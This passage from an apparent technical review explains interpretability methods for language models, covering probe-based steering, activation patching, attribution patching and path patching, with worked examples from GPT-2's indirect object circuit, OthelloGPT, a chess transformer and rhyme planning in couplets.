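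Xun's null results are probably not mainly due to weak pushes. Xun reports that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested. The standard push, which had a length of 1, was also not small compared with the activations' usual component along the probe's direction, which was 2.16 in the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model and 0.038 in the same model after 1,000 steps. But in the example with x₁ and x₂, pushing along (1, −1) has no effect at any strength, even though the model uses r. Xun's results are therefore good evidence that a probe's direction can be a poor way to control a model, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't use the information. Xun similarly describes a null as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing.

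### Which part of the probe matters

A probe's direction can combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* started from a truthfulness direction known to affect behaviour and tested which parts of it produce the effect. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to deceive while judging factual statements as true or false. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features, supplied 16,384 candidate features.

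The experimenters ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

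Part of this difference arises because the experimenters chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Still, the probe-only features flipped several times as many answers as random features did. Removing the probe-only features also changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Someone who judged an edit by the probe's reading would therefore have preferred the features that had less effect on the model.

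Beating a random direction is a weak test, because most random directions have little to do with the task. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used a better control to study absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching ahead. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move off a line because that would expose its king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines, and changing the activation along the pin direction changed the model's estimate of how good the position was.

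The experimenters then tried a control, a direction for positions where a king merely lines up with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. It was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, but at the same strength it had a larger effect than the pin direction did. So the first result doesn't show that the model's estimate depends on pins in particular. The recommended move also rarely changed, even though the estimated value often did. A study that measured only the estimate would have overstated the effect on how the model plays. For the couplet, a similar control would be a direction for the topic of the first line, applied at the same strength as the direction for its rhyme.

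### Othello, where the probe's directions do change the moves

In Othello, players place discs on a board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The input never included the board, but nonlinear probes could predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Changing the activations to match a different board changed the predicted moves to match that board too.

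Linear probes did badly at first because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the model, linear probes reached 98.6% accuracy with the relative labels and 74.5% with black and white. Someone could beat the lower score by remembering where each disc was placed and ignoring every later change of colour.

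Steering is simple with the right labels. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model with eight layers and added the probes' directions for two squares to the activation after layer 4. In one example, this flipped both discs. The moves that had become illegal dropped out of the model's predictions, and the newly legal ones received about the same probability as the other legal moves. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses what the probes read than a flipped answer would be, because the rules of Othello specify in advance which moves should appear and disappear, and general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

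Even here, editing one square sometimes changes another. When Baldwin flipped the corner disc A1 in the model's internal board, the neighbouring disc B2 flipped as well. The edit should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the model gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The directions for the two squares overlap, either because the model represents them that way or because the probe learned that the two discs tend to match.

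High probe accuracy didn't guarantee that steering would work either. A probe for whose turn it was had over 99% accuracy, and steering along its direction in an early layer made the model update its representation of the board and predict mostly correct moves for the other player. Baldwin then trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe for the favoured corner also reached 99%, but steering along its direction worked poorly. The best attempts needed steering at several layers and never fully removed the old preference. Stronger steering gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The same kind of probe scored 93% on a model trained on games without any favoured corner, so the arrangement of discs accounted for much of the probe's accuracy.

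Baldwin's board probes were most accurate at layer 6, but replacing the whole board worked best at layers 4 and 5, in tests covering about 28,000 replacements. Later attention steps undo a change made too early by rebuilding the true board from the list of moves, and a change made too late comes after the model has already worked out much of what it needs to choose a move. The chess study's probe and interventions also peaked at different layers.

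*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, across three multimodal models, the best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to intervene on.

### When a null result means something

A critic can object to any null result by saying that the edit was incomplete or too weak. The strength of this objection depends on what the researcher checked.

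*Decodability is Not Causality* notes that an intervention should be complete, removing all information about the target property, and selective, leaving other information alone. An easy but partial test of completeness is to train a new probe on the edited activations and see whether it does better than guessing. Even if a linear probe does no better, the activations may still encode the property nonlinearly, in a form the model's later MLPs might use. Selectivity matters more when the erasure worsens the model's performance, because the loss of other information may be the cause.

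A researcher who steers a model along a probe's direction should try a range of strengths, up to the point where the model's text starts to break down, because the strength needed varies widely. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusted the strength of each push until the probe's prediction became almost certain. The median strength was between about 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and the direction of the change, but some cases needed as much as 249. These strengths changed the probe's prediction, but they may not change the model's output. The researcher should also steer along the difference between the average activations for the two labels, because the probe's direction may predict the label without affecting the output.

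A positive control helps with all of these problems. If the same kind of edit at the same site succeeds for a property that the model certainly uses, a null result for another property is more believable. Sharma and colleagues' erasure test used bracket type as such a control but did poorly on it, which makes their null results for depth and distance less convincing.

The information may also exist in more than one place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing one layer of the Othello model had some effect, but editing several layers worked better, because the model builds and uses its representation of the board across many layers. In a couplet, the rhyme may likewise be available at more than one position. If a researcher erased every trace of it from the newline and the second line still ended in "night", the model might have read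 the rhyme directly from "fright". That result would show that the information at the newline was not necessary, but the model might still use it when it is available.

Positive results from pushing activations along a chosen direction need careful interpretation, because a strong push can create activations that the model would never produce by itself. Activation patching replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't require choosing a direction or a strength.

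## How activation patching works and what each result implies

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, uses "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, even when both are ordinary sentences. They then:

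1. run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations,
2. run it on the corrupted prompt and score the output,
3. run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the one saved from the clean run,
4. let the later layers compute the rest as usual, and score the output again.

The size of the effect is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

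An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. If patching some site raised the score to 1.7 (a made-up figure), the effect would be

(1.7 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 4.902 / 6.539 ≈ 0.75.

The effect is negative if the patch makes the wrong name even more likely.

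Repeating this at every layer and position gives a chart of where the difference between the prompts matters. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* does this for GPT-2 small's residual stream, using almost the same pair of sentences. In the early layers, only patches at the second "John" restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final "to" without appearing at any of the words between.

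Parts of this chart were certain in advance, because the two runs differ only at the changed name before the first layer, and the model's answer is read from the final position after the last layer. The informative parts are the sharp change at layers 7 and 8 and the lack of any effect at the positions between the name and "to". Even these don't show what the model computes. Nanda points out that the chart would look the same whether the model detects the repeat at the second "John" and sends that fact to "to", or sends the name itself and detects the repeat there.

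### Origins in causal mediation analysis

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to separate the ways in which a cause produces an effect. Suppose a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads like the aspirin, since the input affects them and they affect the output.

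Vig and colleagues mainly tested for gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". Researchers can make this kind of comparison because they can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly, with and without each change.

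In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the same idea to look for stored facts, calling their version causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts about facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restored clean activations.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact as the model processes the end of the name. Later tests show how much this result depends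 on the details of the patch.

### What noising and denoising can each detect

The steps above, called denoising, put clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether the clean activation at a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two small circuits. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of components A and B, and A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. C could need both A and B (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate).

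| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still off | Breaks the answer |
| C = A OR B | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still on |

Noising therefore detects A and B in the AND gate, where each is necessary but not sufficient, but misses both in the OR gate, where each is sufficient but not necessary. Denoising does the opposite. A researcher who patches in only one direction can show only one of these properties, and may wrongly conclude that a component plays no part.

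A patched site is also "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, because the corrupted run still contains everything the two prompts have in common and the patch only has to supply what is missing. The site may do little of the computation itself. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone has no effect, but noising reveals both components.

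Real components often just add their contributions together, and then both noising and denoising detect them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by which method found them. They classed connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as additive.

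The classes were checked by removing connections on the indirect object task. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much harm as removing two, while removing one from an OR gate did very little. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as expected if those components were backups for each other. The classes are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections, because if one returns many more, some of the additive connections end up in the wrong class.

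Comparing noising with denoising isn't informative for every pair of prompts. The model uses the same circuit on both of the John and Mary sentences, and *How to think about activation patching* notes that either could serve as the clean prompt. If an experiment runs every pair twice, with each prompt serving once as the clean one, noising and denoising consist of the same runs and give the same average. The comparison becomes informative when the corrupted prompt doesn't require the circuit, for example when it contains three different names, each used once.

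### A patch finds only what differs between the prompts

Patching has no effect at a site where both prompts produce the same activation, however important the site is. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country. Researchers can use such narrow comparisons to study one property while holding others fixed, but what they can find depends on the prompts they choose.

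Researchers can use different corrupted prompts to study different parts of the same task. In the table below, the clean prompt names John, then Mary, then John again.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer becomes John, who comes first in the list | The answer's identity and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer becomes John, who comes second in the list | The answer's identity but not its position |
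| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether a name is a repeat |

The choice of corruption can determine whether patching finds a circuit's main components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, most of their tests found just one of the three. When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three.

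Two corruptions can change the answer in the same way but test different things. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how models count letters, using prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". Replacing "apple" with "ada" changes the answer from one to two, and so does asking about p's instead of a's. But patching traces information about the word in the first case and about the letter in the second.

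Some pairs of prompts are hard to use. Patching by position requires the tokens in the two prompts to line up, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used only corruptions that kept the number of tokens the same. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that the standard set-up suits open-ended behaviour less well, because changing an instruction may change the whole task, and the score of one token may reveal little about whether the model followed the instruction. The couplet has both problems, because "fright" and its replacement need the same number of tokens, and the model has to write most of a line after the newline before anyone can score the rhyme.

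### Random noise or replacement words

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, which works for any prompt because it doesn't require a matching sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum", on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of patching GPT-2 XL's MLPs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject instead, and was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

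One explanation is that noise removes information but also disrupts the model by creating off-distribution activations, which ordinary text would not produce. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After replacement, they behaved the same way with the names switched. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean signals that normally direct these heads fully restored the score after replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

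Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a larger model, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Still, they recommend replacement wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) agree, and add that noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used can leave the model answering correctly, so there is nothing to restore. With replacement, both prompts are ordinary text, but mixing their activations can still make the model use pathways it doesn't normally use.

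### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues scored patches by the probability of the right answer. The same change in a token's logit can have a small or large effect on its probability, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit raises the probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 27% to about 73%. A component can therefore look more important just because other components have already brought the answer's probability near the middle of the range. The logit difference is less prone to this problem because components' contributions to the residual stream add up, and their effects on the logit difference mostly do too.

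Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in the indirect object task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected both heads.

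In tests of factual recall, the choice of metric affected which of the subject's tokens seemed to matter most. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing words, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratio fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. This weakens the evidence that the subject's last token is especially important.

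The logit difference can also make a site look important when the patch has only damaged the model. Suppose a patch damages GPT-2 small so badly that the model has no preference between "Mary" and "John". The score on the shops sentence would rise from −3.202 to 0, an effect of 0.49, and the site would seem to carry half of the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the separate logits or log-probabilities of the two answers. As a safeguard, *Test, then Route* (2026) includes a patch in its count of flipped answers only if the two possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

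Researchers still use the normalised logit difference. *Test, then Route* reports it alongside flipped answers. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) follows Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to score patches with the logit difference, in models that process images as well as text. This continued use doesn't test the recommendation again, and Zhang and Nanda's own comparisons used only denoising, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

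### How much to patch at once

A single MLP may have too small an effect to detect, so Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Patching together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sums for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10 layers. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

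The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone, as in an AND gate. Patching them together also stops corrupted information from passing through the layers in between. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, and a peak centred on layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small.

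Patching several positions together can catch information that is spread over many tokens, but it can't show which of them matters. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, for example, patches the positions where the two prompts' tokens differ as one group and the remaining positions as another. At the extreme, patching the residual stream at every position in one layer always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the later layers depend on nothing else.

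Patching too few positions can be just as misleading. If "fright" and the newline form an OR gate for the rhyme, noising only one of them leaves the rhyme intact, so a researcher would have to noise both together and then each one separately. Language models also contain backup components that take over when another component fails, which can hide that component's importance in the same way.

### Attribution patching, a faster approximation

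Each patch requires running the model again, so patching every neuron at every position separately isn't practical in a large model. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes:

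estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient.

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate is in the units of the score, before dividing by the gap in score between the clean and corrupted runs. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes every gradient at once. Nanda estimates that covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster this way than with exact patching. The method assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. Nanda found that the approximation works fairly well for small changes, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream.

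Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation. Suppose a head puts 99.8% of its attention on one token in the clean run, and noising would reduce this to 12%. Near 99.8%, small changes hardly affect the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. For typical values, a straight-line estimate predicts a fall of about 2 percentage points instead of 88. They fix this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for later steps.

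The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the indirect part is overestimated by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They also recommend checking the components with the largest estimates by exact patching. This removes false positives, but it still misses important components whose estimates are too low for them to be checked.

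Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

The first term accounts for how the gradient changes along the way, and adding it to the estimate corrects most of the error when the change is small. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

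| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for the indirect object task in two of these models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error. For facts, most of the error remained after five steps, so the estimates are still poor. The correction can also improve rankings. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the 7th largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

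The correction loses much of attribution patching's speed because it needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each head. An exact patch of one head needs only a forward pass and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads where the second-order term is large compared with the original estimate, but finding those heads requires computing that term.

In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many of the estimates' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly, shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining running time to patch exactly the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time only to patch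 the neurons with the largest estimates.

Learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for facts, but raised it by 52% for the indirect object task in one of the two models. On single prompts, the main benefit was more accurate estimates for thousands of less important neurons. Exact patching of the largest estimates had already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

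## How path patching separates the routes between components

Path patching tests whether one head affects another, or the output, without other heads passing the effect along. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to work out how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John".

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the aspirin example, the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines such effects in a way that also works when the effects of different causes don't simply add together.

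Let Y(x, z) be the outcome when the cause has the value x and an intermediate variable has the value z. Suppose that changing the cause to x′ would change the intermediate variable to z′. Then

total effect = Y(x′, z′) − Y(x, z),

direct effect = Y(x′, z) − Y(x, z),

indirect effect = Y(x, z′) − Y(x, z).

The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps its old value. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause stays the same but the intermediate variable takes the value that the changed cause would have given it.

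When one head's output is the cause, the later heads are the intermediate variables, and the logit difference is the outcome, activation patching measures the head's total effect. Vig and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the cause and the component as the intermediate variable, so what they call the indirect effect through a component is the same measurement as the component's total effect on the output.

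### The algorithm

Path patching needs two prompts, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is the head whose influence is in question. A receiver is a place where that influence might arrive, which can be the final residual stream or one of the three inputs to a later head. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies, so testing each input separately shows what kind of influence the sender has. Wang and colleagues use four runs:

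1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the new prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from run 2 and all other heads frozen at their outputs from run 1. Save what each receiver would get as input.
4. Run it on the original prompt again, inserting only the saved inputs at the receivers. Let everything after them recompute as usual, and measure the change in the output.

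Freezing the other heads in run 3 stops them from carrying the sender's change to the receiver. In run 4, later components can respond to the change in the receiver, so the result measures how much the output depends on the connection between sender and receiver. Wang and colleagues froze only attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect in their results can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

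### Tracing the indirect object circuit

For the new prompt, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. They started at the output and worked backwards, using the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next.

| Receiver | Heads that affect it directly | What they do in the Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
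| Final output | 3 name movers | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Name movers' queries | 4 S-inhibition heads | Attend from "to" to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| S-inhibition heads' values | 2 duplicate token heads and 2 induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads' keys | 2 previous token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |

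The first step also revealed the two heads that lower the correct name's score. The full circuit of 26 heads also includes three with weaker versions of the roles in the table and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers fail.

Path patching found these connections but could not show what information they carry. To learn what the name movers do, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

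The S-inhibition heads were tested with ordinary activation patching, using sentences that changed either which name was repeated or where it first appeared. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing the name signal alone only lowered it to 1.77. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and the name itself matters less.

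When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model preferred "John" 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although they concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

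The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit's 26 attention heads show how information moves between positions, but some of the computation happens outside them.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted path patching to test any claim that a certain set of paths produces a behaviour. They change all the paths outside that set and check that the output stays the same, whereas Wang and colleagues change a path that may matter and look for a drop in performance.

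Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀, a researcher sets x₃ to a different input and leaves the other three alone. If the claim is right, the output won't change. In practice it nearly always changes a little, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the size of the change over many inputs and compare it with a baseline:

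proportion explained = 1 − (average change from the unimportant paths) / (average change in the baseline).

Researchers have applied path patching to induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the standard explanation, a previous token head stores at "athan" the information that the preceding token was "N". An induction head at the second "N" uses this information to attend to "athan" and copy it.

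Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs and two induction heads. They used the model's loss on ordinary web text as the score. The baseline changed every path through those two heads, and they added paths to the explanation in stages.

| Paths in the explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Adding first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
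| Adding matches on several recent tokens, not just one | 55.2% |
| Adding paths that let one head favour words likely to recur | 73.5% |

The standard explanation therefore misses most of what the two heads do on this text. The last addition came from looking at individual words where the explanation fit poorly. These were often names that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport", even where the preceding words gave no reason to expect a repeat. One of the "induction" heads apparently also raised the scores of earlier words that tend to recur.

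A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any majority of them would explain 100% of the behaviour, even though the model uses all of them.

The number of paths a researcher has to include also depends on whether they denoise or noise. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising needs only two paths, from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes the clean signal on by itself. If the researcher noises everything else instead, they also have to keep the path from the head to the neuron clean.

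### One small model and three methods

A model with only two routes shows how the three methods relate. Suppose the word at the end of the first line holds a number a = r, where r is +1 for one rhyme and −1 for another. At some layer, the newline copies it, so b = a. The output is

y = αa + βb, with α + β = 2,

and a positive output means the first rhyme. The clean run has r = +1 and an output of 2, while the corrupted run has r = −1 and an output of −2. The table shows noising effects as fractions of that gap, for three choices of (α, β).

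| Test | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy at the newline, after the copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patching the word before the copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patching the word after the copy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patching the newline after the copy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Path from the word straight to the output | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path from the word through the newline to the output | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

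Probing can't distinguish the three models. At the newline, a probe is perfectly accurate even for (2, 0), where the output doesn't depend on b. Patching the word before the copy can't distinguish them either, because the change then travels along both routes.

After the copy, patching the word makes the output −α + β, an effect of α/2, and patching the newline has an effect of β/2. In the (0, 2) model, the effect therefore moves entirely from the word to the newline at the copying layer. A researcher who patches both positions at every layer will see the word's effect fall as the newline's rises.

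Ma and Rui call this pattern a representational handoff. They found it in Gemma-3-27B around layer 30 and traced it to five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the word worked at every layer and patching the newline did almost nothing, as in the (2, 0) model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a similar case. The newline's activations depended on the last word of the previous line, but replacing them at every layer moved the next line's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline.

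A handoff shows which position the model reads the rhyme from, but not whether it has already chosen a word. In the small model, r could equally represent the sound of "fright" or a decision to end on "night".

In this model, a single step copies all the information from the word to the newline, so patching activations before and after that step reveals as much as path patching does. A real model may copy the information through many heads in different layers, or by way of the comma. A researcher who found an effect at the newline would then not know which heads had brought the information there, but could find out by path patching with each head in turn as the sender.

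### What the researcher holds fixed

Studies that report "the effect of head A on head B" can measure different things, depending on whether other components are free to respond. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) left them free. Its scores therefore include any route from A to B through intermediate components, and the paper notes that a high score does not establish direct communication between the two heads. Ma and Rui replace the residual stream at the rhyme word, save the outputs of chosen heads at the newline, and insert those outputs into a clean run. They also freeze nothing else while saving the outputs, so a later head's output can include changes that reached it through earlier heads.

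Freezing components after the patched one can also change which components look important. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the name movers in GPT-2 small with their backups. Noising had an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which made the backups look far more important. They then repeated the comparison while holding various sets of later heads at their original values, so that those heads couldn't compensate for the loss. The average effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

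Both rankings are valid, but they measure different effects. Letting later heads respond measures how much the model's performance drops when a component is removed, while holding them fixed comes closer to measuring what the component contributes in normal operation. The second measurement is usually more relevant for locating a computation, but a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs the first.

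### Too many routes to test

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and even faster when each head counts separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. That gives 13¹² routes, or about 23 trillion, even without counting MLPs or positions, which is too many to test them all.

There are far fewer single connections, with 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes before the other, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values count separately. Working backwards reduces the number further, because a researcher tests only connections into heads already found to matter. Barez and colleagues describe a method called ACDC that automates this search. ACDC patches each connection and removes it if the score changes by less than a set threshold. It examines what feeds into a connection only if that connection is kept, so it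 misses an important chain of heads if the effect of the chain's last link falls just below the threshold.

Even this takes a lot of compute in larger models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that look irrelevant, based on their weights and on how much their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of the search space on average and cut the compute needed for path patching by 60% to 93%, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The circuits largely overlapped with those from the full search. But if the first stage wrongly discards a head, path patching can't recover it.

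### Combinations that no prompt produces

Sending a change along one path but not another requires the same component to have two values at once. Testing the route through the newline in the small model means giving the newline a = −1 while the output still receives a = +1. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that data generally can't reveal such an effect without stronger assumptions, because no person ever has both values.

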